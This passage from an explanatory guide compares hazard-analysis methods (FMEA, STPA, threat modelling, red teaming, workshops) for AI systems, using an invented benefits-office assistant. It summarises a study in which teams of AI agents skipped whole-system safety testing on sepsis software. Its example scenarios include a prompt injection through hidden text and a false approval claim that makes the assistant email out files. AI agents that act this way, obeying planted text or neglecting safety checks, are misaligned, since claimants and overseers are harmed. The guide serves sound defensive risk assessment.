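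The second row leads to the most serious scenario. A father earns €1,450 a month, just over the €1,400 limit, and pays €300 a month for his child's medical treatment. The rules let a caseworker deduct such costs, which would bring his income to €1,150. The office wanted a person to make this judgement, so it had the assistant apply the standard limit and mention any unusual costs in a note. The assistant drafts a refusal and notes the treatment costs. The caseworker, on the fifty-eighth draft of the day, approves the refusal after 20 seconds, and the family goes without support it was entitled to.

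The assistant followed its specification, the letter went to the right person and nobody attacked the system. One could call the approval a human failure, and an FMEA could include it in the row for the caseworker's step. But a team that wrote "carelessness" as the cause would probably recommend training, which does not create more time. In the fourth step of STPA, the team has to ask why approving seemed reasonable:

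| Why the caseworker approved | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The manager counts closed claims, and a correction takes longer than an approval | The manager assigns no more drafts than a caseworker has time to read |
| The appeals team never tells caseworkers which refusals it overturned | Each caseworker gets their overturned decisions back within a week |
| After hundreds of good drafts, the caseworker believes that the assistant has already considered hardship | The draft states that nobody has assessed hardship, and asks the caseworker to do so |

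The third requirement is the easiest to introduce but also the weakest, because a tired caseworker can tick another box without reading. The office can measure this by adding 20 invented files with obvious hardship to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers notice. If they notice only nine, the manager can use the result as evidence when asking the council for a different target.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

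The most direct comparison of the two methods on an AI system is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers the image generators of 2023. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to three stages in the life of a text-to-image system, which turns a written description into a picture. They wanted to see whether methods designed for aeroplanes and power plants would, unchanged, reveal social and ethical harms. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems.

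| Stage | What they examined | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Filtering pictures and captions before training | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | An image generator with a filter before it and another after it | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A film-maker preparing a storyboard for a client | 11 | 9 |

The FMEA covered six filtering steps in data processing, such as removing sensitive data and non-English captions. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words that a particular social group uses. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished system could work badly for artists from those groups. The same problem appeared in the STPA.

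Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. It also showed that, in the integration stage, the product team adjusted the image generator but never saw the results from the filters that another team had designed. Rismani and colleagues note that published research rarely covers such problems, partly because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

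In the third stage, the FMEA mostly found ways the tool could fail the artist, such as refusing prompts in the artist's own language. STPA included the client, who might explain the film's purpose or audience too late.

Each method produced 47 entries in total, but this does not show that they are equally good at finding harms. The researchers did not try to make the lists complete. They examined four of the six control actions in the first stage, and three of the film-maker's seven steps in the last. The lead author carried out all six analyses, with comments from three colleagues, so an idea from one method could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They could not check the lists against real failures, because most of the events had not happened.

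The difference between the methods also depends partly on how the analysts set them up. In the first stage, the FMEA's rows were filtering steps, so none covered a team being late. If the analysts had added "deliver the requirements" as a step, they would probably have found the same problem using the standard FMEA prompt "late". The advantage of STPA is that analysts have to draw the teams and managers before looking for problems.

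Analysing one stage took 10 to 12 hours, or roughly 60 to 72 hours for all six, not counting the interviews and workshops. The benefits office could probably spare the time for one STPA of the approval process, which involves fewer teams.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

Some of the same researchers had already asked people in industry whether they would use such methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) report interviews, held between June and August 2022, with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using that of a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each explanation and ten on discussion.

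The participants liked the structure that FMEA and STPA offered, because their own practices varied from project to project. Several thought that FMEA paid too little attention to how people interact with a system. They valued STPA for starting with the people affected and what they could lose, but found it less familiar and expected it to need more training and cooperation between teams. One ethicist warned that arrows for control and feedback are poor substitutes for real social relationships.

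Many doubted that their companies would support either method. Product teams earned recognition for launching products, and the people who found a risk often had no power to fix it. One product manager said that companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". These first impressions come from people with no background in safety engineering, mostly at large companies in North America. They are good evidence about obstacles but weak evidence about how well the methods work.

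Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can settle whether a system is good for society. An analysis might slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender, but it would not answer the objection that nobody should automate this judgement at all.

### Adapting STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* adapts STPA for AI in a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The researchers developed it from three cases: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an artificial pancreas that learns how much insulin to give, and the use of image generators for storyboards.

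PHASE keeps the four steps but changes how analysts carry them out. The list of losses includes social harms, such as loss of privacy or justice, as well as injury and poor performance. The guide suggests four to six losses and no more than ten. Analysts draw the system's boundary around a process that people can control, such as preparing data or using the product, because developers have little control over what a model learns. They also consider how an update or a new use could make the system unsafe if its safeguards aren't changed to match.

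PHASE also allows for changes in an AI system's place in the control structure. A warning system normally advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its alarms, the system effectively controls them. The same could happen at the benefits office without any change to the software. If the manager demanded a written explanation for every correction but none for an approval, the assistant would in practice decide most claims.

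In the sepsis case, the hazard was a wrong diagnosis. The model could be acceptably accurate when tested alone, and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an imperfect alarm or trusted it too much. Tracing the scenario back through the control structure helps show whether the cause was missing training data, a weakness in the model, a doctor who did not know how to use the alarm, or two of these together.

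The evidence for PHASE consists of these three cases, feedback from workshops and a pilot with graduate students. None of the cases involves an agent, and Rismani and colleagues did not measure whether analysts find more hazards with PHASE than with ordinary STPA. They acknowledge that the result depends on the analysts' values and on what the analysts include in the diagram, and they suggest that several people work separately and compare their lists. The same group of researchers produced much of the evidence in all three studies, so an independent test would be especially useful.

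### Teams of agents

The way agents divide up work can also cause harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

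The agents could not meet both goals, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal they gave up. A single agent did the whole job, whereas in the team a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a separate agent. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

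With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

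The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

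This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. The language model that recorded these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. However, it had to support each judgement with a quotation. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. All the models were from the Claude family, and both tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals that real projects may not have.

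The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. In STPA terms, the missing control action was a test of the complete system, and this remedy made one controller responsible for it. Having the agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, making every agent responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

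Suppose the software company split the benefits assistant into one agent that reads documents and another that drafts decisions. The reading agent might read the bill for a child's treatment but pass on only the father's income, because that was its task. Without the bill, the drafting agent would have no reason to write a note about hardship. The office should name one agent to check the complete draft against the file and one person to take responsibility for the result.

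### Scenario workshops

STPA helps a team work backwards from a loss, but somebody has to think of the loss first, and scenario workshops can help with that. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts two methods from strategic foresight, the practice of planning for possible futures. Both are meant to avoid common problems of ordinary brainstorming, where people have to wait their turn to speak and may keep quiet for fear of criticism.

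In a *Futures Wheel*, the group writes a change in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next. It puts the answers in a ring around the change, then asks the same question about each answer, until there are three rings. At the benefits office, the change could be "the assistant drafts every decision", and one chain could be:

1. Caseworkers stop working out incomes themselves.
2. Experienced caseworkers retire, and their replacements have never learned how.
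3. The model provider has a two-week outage, nobody can decide claims by hand, and 600 households wait for their money.

The loss of skill would do damage even without an outage. As caseworkers who know local wages leave, the office will catch fewer payslip errors, even though the assistant has not changed. To preserve the skill, each caseworker could decide five claims a month by hand before seeing the assistant's draft. This would also give the office a regular check on the assistant.

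In the version Govers and colleagues describe, the group adds an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps the wheel tidy, but it could exclude an effect that only one person has experienced. If only a former claimant finds an effect plausible, the office should keep it and look for evidence.

In *Empathy Mapping*, the group chooses one person and considers what that person sees, hears, thinks, feels, says and does. Govers and colleagues asked groups to choose one person they could relate to and one they could not. The benefits office might choose a carer who once had to repay benefits after an official's mistake:

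| Prompt | The carer |
|---|---|
| Sees | A notice on the application page that AI will compare the application with past records |
| Hears | A neighbour's story that "the computer" stopped a payment |
| Thinks | Another mistake could mean another debt |
| Feels | Watched |
| Says | "We'll manage" |
| Does | Closes the page and borrows money for the rent |

The carer was eligible, the notice was accurate, and the assistant never received an application it could mishandle. The office has no record of the harm, and the manager may count the drop in applications as a success because it shortens waiting times. To check for this harm, the office could compare applications from each district before and after the launch, and ask local advice centres who has come to them.

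A group of officials might not have thought of this carer. *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, recommends asking the people who will use a technology, such as journalists for a journalism tool, to write scenarios about it, both good and bad. At the benefits office, claimants should write some too, because the assistant affects them even though they don't use it. CASMI also suggests studying past incidents and changing one assumption at a time. The office could ask what caseworkers would do differently if the manager counted correct decisions instead of closed claims.

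People who have trouble listing harms unaided can start from a story. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), language models wrote stories about future medical systems, and people decided what was harmful in them. The study measured how many kinds of harm people identified, so it supports using stories to find more kinds. It does not support using stories to rank harms, because it did not measure whether the harms were plausible or serious.

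### Harm prompting by language models

A language model can also suggest the harms itself. *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), describes a program that takes a planned use of AI and combines common kinds of bad AI behaviour with the groups of people who could suffer from them, to generate examples of harm. *ECHO* (2025) applies a related method to bias, asking both language models and online workers what harm could follow from short hypothetical cases. Other tools draw on past experience. BLIP, for example, collects accounts of unwanted consequences from online articles, according to *RiskLens* (2026).

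Farsight shows developers news reports about related incidents while they write instructions for a model, and generates possible uses, affected people and harms that they can edit. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested it with 42 people at Google who had experience writing such instructions. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a different system using Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

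| What they used in between | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

At first, most participants looked for harms by starting with what the software could get wrong, much as in an FMEA. Afterwards, more of them started with who would use it and for what. Those who had used Farsight were especially likely to consider people affected indirectly and harms that could occur even when the software worked, such as students using a summariser to cheat.

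A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better one. Seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of the harms, with three raters for each harm, and neither rating changed significantly. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a real change could easily have gone undetected. The final task also took place in the same session, so it is unclear whether the new habits lasted.

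Participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. One harm in Farsight's output was that students without a maths app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others rejected the idea that an app could harm people who did not use it. A benefits office that took the second view would discard the carer's scenario as soon as somebody suggested it.

Wang and colleagues tested people working alone, but teams usually do impact assessments. Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams with assistance produced better assessments of a chatbot companion and had a better experience. Assistance hardly improved the assessments of a system that allocates donated kidneys. The researchers suggest that current AI may help less with tasks that require deep expertise. Ten workshops are few for comparing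 two systems and several methods, but the benefits office should probably expect results closer to the kidney case, because the harms there depend on local rules and working conditions.

Participants also used the assistance less when thinking of ideas than when grouping them and choosing remedies, and they preferred to ask for it themselves. The researchers recommend that AI give hints in the early stage only when a group is stuck. This would also reduce the risk that people accept whatever a model suggests, as the students with ChatGPT did in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot. At the benefits office, caseworkers and former claimants could write their own scenarios first and then ask a model which groups of people they had left out.

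## Which technique reveals which harms

An assessor rarely has time to use every technique thoroughly, so this table lists two for each kind of harm. The first is the best place to start because it is most likely to reveal the harm, and the second is useful for checking the result or filling gaps.

| Harm type | First technique | Second technique | Reason for the first choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
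| Wrong output | FMEA | Red teaming with ordinary cases | The team has to write down what each step should produce before asking how it could go wrong | Study |
| Unequal performance | FMEA, with ratings for each group | Red teaming by members of those groups | An average can hide errors that affect only a few people | Case study |
| Privacy leak | Data-flow review | Red teaming | The assessor checks every recipient, including honest ones | Study |
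| Reuse of data | Data-flow review | Scenario workshop | The assessor asks what each copy is for and who else might want it | Reasoning |
| Poisoning | Threat modelling | Red teaming | The team lists who can change what the system reads | Case study |
| Fraud and misuse | Threat modelling | Red teaming | The team starts from what a person wants, so it can find harm even when the system works perfectly | Reasoning |
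| Jailbreak | Red teaming | Threat modelling | Nobody can predict from a design how a model will respond to a particular text | Study |
| Prompt injection | Threat modelling | Red teaming | The design shows which outsiders can get text to the model | Case study |
| Tool abuse | Red teaming | Data-flow review | A test shows what the tools really allow, whatever the manual claims | Study |
| Over-reliance | STPA | A test with planted errors | The team has to explain why a reviewer would approve a bad draft | Reasoning |
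| Slow social effects | Scenario workshop | STPA | People who know the work can imagine effects that no short test would show | Reasoning |

"Study" means researchers have measured how well the first technique finds this kind of harm, although for wrong output the evidence comes from hospitals. "Case study" means the technique found the harm in one worked example, and "reasoning" means the choice is based only on how the technique works. None of the studies compares all the techniques on one kind of harm, so even in the best-supported rows the evidence shows only that the first technique works, and ranking it above the others is a judgement.

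The order for prompt injection is debatable, because only a test can show whether the model obeys a hidden instruction. But starting from the design covers every document an outsider can write, including ones testers might not think to use. For tool abuse, red teaming comes first because the three AI-specific threat modelling methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried all missed excessive permissions. A team that already has a reliable list of permissions could start with that instead.

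### Where the blind spots come from

The harms a team finds depend on what it examines first. Failure mode analysis starts with a function, data-flow review with a kind of data, threat modelling with an adversary, and red teaming with a running system. A team will probably miss a harm if nothing at its starting point leads to it.

In the benefits office example, a family lost its income after the fraud team searched the error log. An FMEA team would find nothing wrong with the log, because it records errors as intended. A threat modelling team would probably not list the fraud team as attackers, because they are colleagues doing their job. Red teamers would have finished their two weeks of testing long before anyone asked for a copy of the log. A data-flow reviewer has a good chance of finding the problem, because the log contains claimants' emails and the reviewer has to ask why they are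 there. But the same reviewer would see nothing wrong with the cleaner's refusal.

STPA starts with losses and the people and programs in control, so it can reveal that a caseworker has no time to read the files. It could miss a carer who was too afraid to apply, because the control structure covers only people whose claims the office handles.

An assessor can use the same reasoning to predict what an unfamiliar technique will miss. A *benchmark*, for instance, starts with a fixed set of test questions, so it covers a system's answers but not what people do with them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call these first-order and second-order effects. They argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to second-order effects, such as changes in people's behaviour or work, and that it is hard to design benchmark tasks that bring out over-reliance.

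*Reality Check*, a position paper, recommends combining red teaming, which identifies failures, with *field testing*, which shows how often those failures occur in regular use. The paper does not measure how much field testing adds. At the benefits office, a field test could mean giving the assistant to five caseworkers for three months and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it.

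### Fifteen scenarios in one grid

The next table shows which techniques would probably reveal each of 15 harm scenarios from the benefits office. "Yes" means the technique would lead a team to the whole scenario. "Part" means it would reveal a cause or a weakness but probably not the harm.

| Scenario | FMEA | Data-flow review | Threat modelling | Red teaming | STPA or workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
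| 1. An unusually high payslip leads to a wrongful refusal | Yes | – | – | – | Part |
| 2. Translation drops a mention of disability | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 3. A wrongful refusal arrives too late for an appeal | Part | – | – | – | Yes |
| 4. A routine reply tells a landlord about a tenant's epilepsy | Part | Yes | Part | – | – |
| 5. The model provider keeps a psychiatric report that the office deleted | – | Yes | Part | – | – |
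| 6. The fraud team searches the error log | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| 7. Hidden text makes the assistant email out a tenant's file | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | – |
| 8. An employee changes the income limit in the rules folder | Part | – | Yes | – | – |
| 9. A fraud group claims in other people's names | – | – | Yes | Part | – |
| 10. A caseworker looks up a former partner's address | – | Part | Yes | – | – |
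| 11. A man learns of his partner's secret claim through a long email exchange | – | Part | Part | Yes | – |
| 12. A false claim of approval gets a letter sent | Part | – | Part | Yes | – |
| 13. A new filter blocks people who have fled violence | If repeated | – | – | Yes | – |
| 14. A caseworker with 80 drafts a day misses a child's medical costs | Part | – | – | – | Yes |
| 15. A carer is too afraid to apply | – | – | – | – | Yes |

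Only the hidden text gets "yes" from two techniques. Leaving out any one column would lose two or three scenarios.

Partial findings are also useful. An FMEA team that lists "the letter leaves before the caseworker approves it" has found half of scenario 12, and a threat modelling team that notices the missing check on the email tool has found the weakness behind the scenario. Either team could recommend the right fix without knowing how often a polite lie would work.

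The filter in scenario 13 did not exist when the office did its first FMEA. If the team had added a row for the filter before anyone built it, the prompt "excessive" would have led them to ask what happens when the filter blocks too much. That would have taken a few minutes and revealed the problem.

The grid is an illustration, not evidence. Its columns divide neatly because the scenarios are invented and most were first used as examples of what one particular technique can find. A grid built from 15 real complaints would probably be messier, and some rows might not be covered by any technique.

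### Studies that compare techniques

No published study seems to have applied FMEA, data-flow review, threat modelling and red teaming to the same AI system. The nearest comparisons cover fewer techniques or examine systems without AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company's coding agent. They got complementary results, but they had ruled out FMEA beforehand as less suited to risks that arise from interactions.

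*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied hazard analysis at a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA. The other used the *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the work step by step and asks what would happen if something went differently. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

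| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, with a lunch break |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Share that the other group also found | Less than half | Less than half |

Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. Potts and colleagues conclude that organisations should use several methods and combine the results with other sources.

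That advice is sensible, but the experiment does not show that the methods caused the difference, because different people attended the two workshops. When Shebl and colleagues gave two hospital teams the same technique, both teams found only 17 of about 50 failure modes. The two groups at the warfarin service might therefore have disagreed just as much if both had used FMEA. Deciding which risks count as the same is also hard. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and had to add a category for partial matches.

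Researchers would need to test each technique with several teams to separate its effect from that of the people using it. Until someone does this, an assessor should use a different team for each technique. If the same colleagues do the FMEA and the threat modelling, they will probably overlook the same harms in both.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares four methods on an open-source medical records program, although all four are for finding the same kind of problem, security vulnerabilities. The methods were two kinds of manual attack, automated attacks and automated code scanning. Scanning found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory manual attacks, in which testers could follow their own ideas, found more severe ones. Each method found some that the others missed. The manual methods found at least roughly as many vulnerabilities per hour as the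 automated ones.

A related survey, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), notes that simulated attacks can reveal complex weaknesses but overlook simple ones that a systematic tool would catch. At the benefits office, for example, a tester who spends a week developing a fifteen-email conversation may never notice that every caseworker can open every record.

STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of methods from other industries, caution that its advantage over established techniques is still disputed and that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. Either view supports using STPA alongside FMEA, but only the inventors' claim would justify replacing FMEA with it.

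### A test against 499 real incidents

Records of real harm provide a rough check on the matching table. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two kinds of harm, the people or groups affected, and every type of failure that contributed. If a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case.

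About 60% of the incidents (301) involved a failure in how people used the system. Another 24% involved its development and evaluation, 22% its design and 2% its release. Some incidents belong to more than one group. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about which technique would most plausibly have raised each type of failure beforehand:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Technique |
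|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% | Threat modelling |
| Problems with collecting and using data | 86 | 17% | Data-flow review |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% | Scenario workshop |
| False statements presented as fact | 56 | 11% | FMEA |
| Output that does not suit the context | 36 | 7% | FMEA |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% | FMEA, with ratings for each group |
| Professional use without proper checking | 23 | 5% | STPA |
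| Weakness against hostile prompts | 19 | 4% | Red teaming |
| Safety feature that failed or caused a new problem | 13 | 3% | Red teaming |

Five rarer types, such as uses that the developer had not anticipated, make up the rest.

Threat modelling works well, but only when it covers how someone could use a system to harm others. A team that looked only for attacks on its own system would have missed most of the malicious uses, which largely involved *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). In several cases, criminals imitated a company's executives to steal money.

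The row for unwelcome use supports adding workshops to the four main techniques. Several magazines received so many AI-generated stories that they stopped accepting submissions online. The software wrote the stories as requested, and many senders may have meant no harm. An editor at a workshop could easily have predicted the result.

Some incidents needed two failures. When lawyers cited invented cases in court, the model had made them up and the lawyers had not checked them. An FMEA of the model would probably have revealed the first failure, and an STPA of the law firm the second.

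Most of the incidents hurt people or groups who had not used the system. Li and colleagues do not give exact shares, but they report that violations of personal autonomy, such as impersonation, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Political and economic harms affected society at large, also with one exception. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that the victim was usually the person using the system. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. For either kind of system, a team that considers only users or only bystanders will miss many victims.

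Red teaming can be worthwhile despite its small share in the table, because it can also expose false statements and because companies rarely publish the problems they find and fix before launch.

The databases are also likely to miss harms that build up slowly, because they record single events. They probably contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes. Over-reliance and loss of benefits each appear only once among the 499 incidents. The study therefore cannot be used to test the last two rows of the matching table, and its percentages are a poor guide to what will go wrong at a benefits office.

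Matching techniques to incidents is also much too easy in hindsight. Anyone who knows that criminals imitated an executive can see that threat modelling would have covered it. A fairer test would be to give each team a technique and a description of the system from before the incident, then count how many teams predicted what happened.

Identifying a harm does not always enable a developer to prevent it. People who make deepfakes do not carry out impact assessments, so the developer would have to do the threat modelling. In the cases of fake sexual images where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an open-source model. The model's developer may have had little control over the model by then.

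### When the categories blur

The techniques overlap. An FMEA can include an attack as a cause of failure. Threat modelling teams use data-flow diagrams, and LINDDUN, a threat modelling method, also helps with data-flow reviews. Red teamers can submit ordinary payslips as well as malicious ones.

Good analysts do borrow freely between techniques, but having room on a form for a harm does not lead anyone to think of it. The benefits office's FMEA has room for a vindictive former partner, but none of its five prompts would make a team imagine one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* similarly treats threat modelling as a kind of risk modelling in which the path from hazard to harm usually includes an adversary who intends the harm. A team that adds a list of adversaries to its FMEA is therefore doing some threat modelling, even if it still calls the document an FMEA.

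The names of the techniques are therefore a poor guide to what an assessment covers. Suppose a consultant gives the benefits office an FMEA, a threat model and a red-team report, all based on the same list of six software functions. Nobody has traced a medical report to the model provider or asked what a caseworker might want from the lookup tool. A single workshop that considered functions, data, adversaries and working conditions in turn might have covered more.

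### An order of work

The techniques work better in sequence, because each can use what the previous one found. Once the office has described the system and drawn the data-flow diagram, a reasonable order is:

| Step | What it produces | How the next steps use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario workshop and short STPA | Losses, people affected, and who controls what | Severity ratings for the FMEA and assets for the threat model |
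| 2. Data-flow review | Copies, recipients and flows that nobody can justify | Fewer flows to analyse, and a list of what an attacker could reach |
| 3. FMEA | Failure modes, and safeguards that may not hold | Ordinary test cases, and failures that an attacker could cause on purpose |
| 4. Threat modelling | Attack routes, with the guesses marked | Attacks for the red team to try first |
| 5. Red teaming | What worked and how often | Better estimates for the FMEA and the attack trees |

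The false claim of approval shows how this works. In the STPA, the team records the caseworker's approval as the control that prevents bad letters. The data-flow review shows that the assistant can send email without that approval. In the FMEA, the team adds the failure mode "the letter leaves before the caseworker approves it" and guesses that it is rare. During threat modelling, someone points out that a former partner would have a reason to cause this failure deliberately. The red team tries it and succeeds in four of 20 attempts, so the team raises the occurrence rating.

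Nobody seems to have tested this order against others, but there are practical reasons for it. Rismani and colleagues, after applying FMEA and STPA to image generators, recommend starting with STPA because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change one part or step. At the benefits office, the city council could reconsider its target for waiting times before it signs a contract, but would probably resist doing so two weeks before launch. Rismani and colleagues also suggest giving FMEA to people who know one product or process well, and STPA to someone with an overview of the teams involved.

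The data-flow review comes early because removing data is often cheaper than protecting it. If the office decides that a doctor's certificate is enough for most claims, the later teams will have far fewer medical reports to consider. Red teaming comes last because it requires a working system and benefits most from a list of targets. But if the software company offers a trial version before the office signs the contract, the office should spend a day attacking it, since a serious weakness might change the decision to buy.

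The office then has to repeat the process. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends updating risk models with evaluations, incidents and red-team results. The office should also add an FMEA row for every fix, because a fix is a new part of the system and can fail like any other part.

The results are easier to combine if every team writes its findings as harm scenarios with the same five fields. Some entries will look like duplicates. In scenarios 4 and 7, for example, a landlord receives a tenant's medical details through the same email tool. These entries should stay separate because they need different controls. If hidden text prompts the assistant to email a file, an approval check has a good chance of stopping it. But a busy caseworker could easily approve a routine reply that mentions epilepsy, so that scenario needs a limit on what the assistant puts into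 an email.

Koessler and Schuett add that using a technique may be cheaper than acting on its results. The office should therefore set aside time for fixes when it plans the search. If it has ten weeks before launch and spends nine looking for harms, it won't have time to fix many of the problems it finds.

### A low-stakes tool

Most AI tools do not need all five steps. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest choosing safeguards based on how much damage a failure could do, what resources are available and whether adversaries are a concern. The same considerations can determine how thoroughly to search for harms. They consider ordinary good design, such as access control, generally enough for low-value, low-complexity systems. One of their examples is a reporting tool that trained staff use internally and that cannot change any data. They base this advice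 on their experience of building AI systems, not on an experiment.

Suppose the benefits office wants a tool that turns its monthly figures into charts. Two people could assess it in an hour with four questions:

- What happens if a chart is wrong?
- Does the tool receive any data about individuals?
- Can an outsider influence what it reads, or can it do anything besides draw?
- Will anyone make decisions about people with the charts?

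If every answer is harmless, they can write half a page and stop. A worrying answer shows which technique they need. For example, if the manager plans to use the charts to rank caseworkers by the number of claims they close, the tool would strengthen the incentive that led a caseworker to approve a refusal after 20 seconds. The office should then do a short STPA, even though the software only draws charts.

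### A small team

A team of three can cover all the starting points in two days if it skips scoring and accepts incomplete coverage. SWIFT is a good substitute for a full FMEA. The SWIFT group at the warfarin service found about 30 risks an hour, compared with about 13 for the FMEA group, although the FMEA group also rated each risk and decided which ones needed more analysis. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a SWIFT study that listed 102 risks. The study's top 20 recommendations covered an estimated 75% of the total risk. Such estimates depend on the participants' judgement, but they suggest that a small team can concentrate on a short list.

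On the first morning, the team could go through the assistant's work and ask questions such as "What if nobody opens the application?" or "What if the payslips come from two employers?" In the afternoon, it could follow the most sensitive kind of data to everyone who receives it. The next morning, it could list five people who might want to misuse the assistant and what each can already do, then try ten attacks and ten ordinary applications on a test copy. That afternoon, it could show the results to a caseworker and a former claimant, who should also get a chance to add harms.

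A full STPA is too much for two days. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a simpler method, *bow tie analysis*, and using STPA only for complex issues. The team writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It then adds safeguards that should stop each cause from leading to the event or limit each consequence. For a wrongful refusal, the left side could include the misread payslip, with a visible calculation as the safeguard. The right side could include rent arrears, with provisional support during an appeal as the safeguard.

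The drawing quickly shows where a safeguard is missing. But it treats each path separately, so it would probably miss the refusal that arrives too late to appeal. It also cannot help with an event that nobody thought to put in the middle.

If the team has only one day, it should choose its starting point by the worst harm the system could plausibly cause. If the system mainly informs decisions about people, the team should usually start with its functions. If the system holds sensitive records but cannot act on them, the team should start by tracing where the data goes. For an agent that reads strangers' documents and can send email, the team should start by listing adversaries and running a few quick tests. The benefits office's assistant informs decisions, handles sensitive records and can send email, so the team needs all three starting points and more than one day.

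## Judging whether the search has gone far enough

At some point the benefits office has to stop looking for harms and start fixing the ones it has found. The length of its list is a poor guide to when, because a team can lengthen the list just by splitting scenarios more finely. Even repeated expert searches can miss a lot. GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform, had six independent professional audits in thirteen years. Paganini (2026), in *What an LLM Can Find*, reports that a later review with a language model found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities for about $3,140 in usage fees, although some may have been in code written since the last audit.

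A test that finds nothing is weak evidence too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attacks they make and which tools the model can use. Simple statistics can show how weak the evidence is.

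### The rule of three

Suppose the office sends the assistant 300 invented applications, chosen at random from a large and varied collection, and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tries without a failure.

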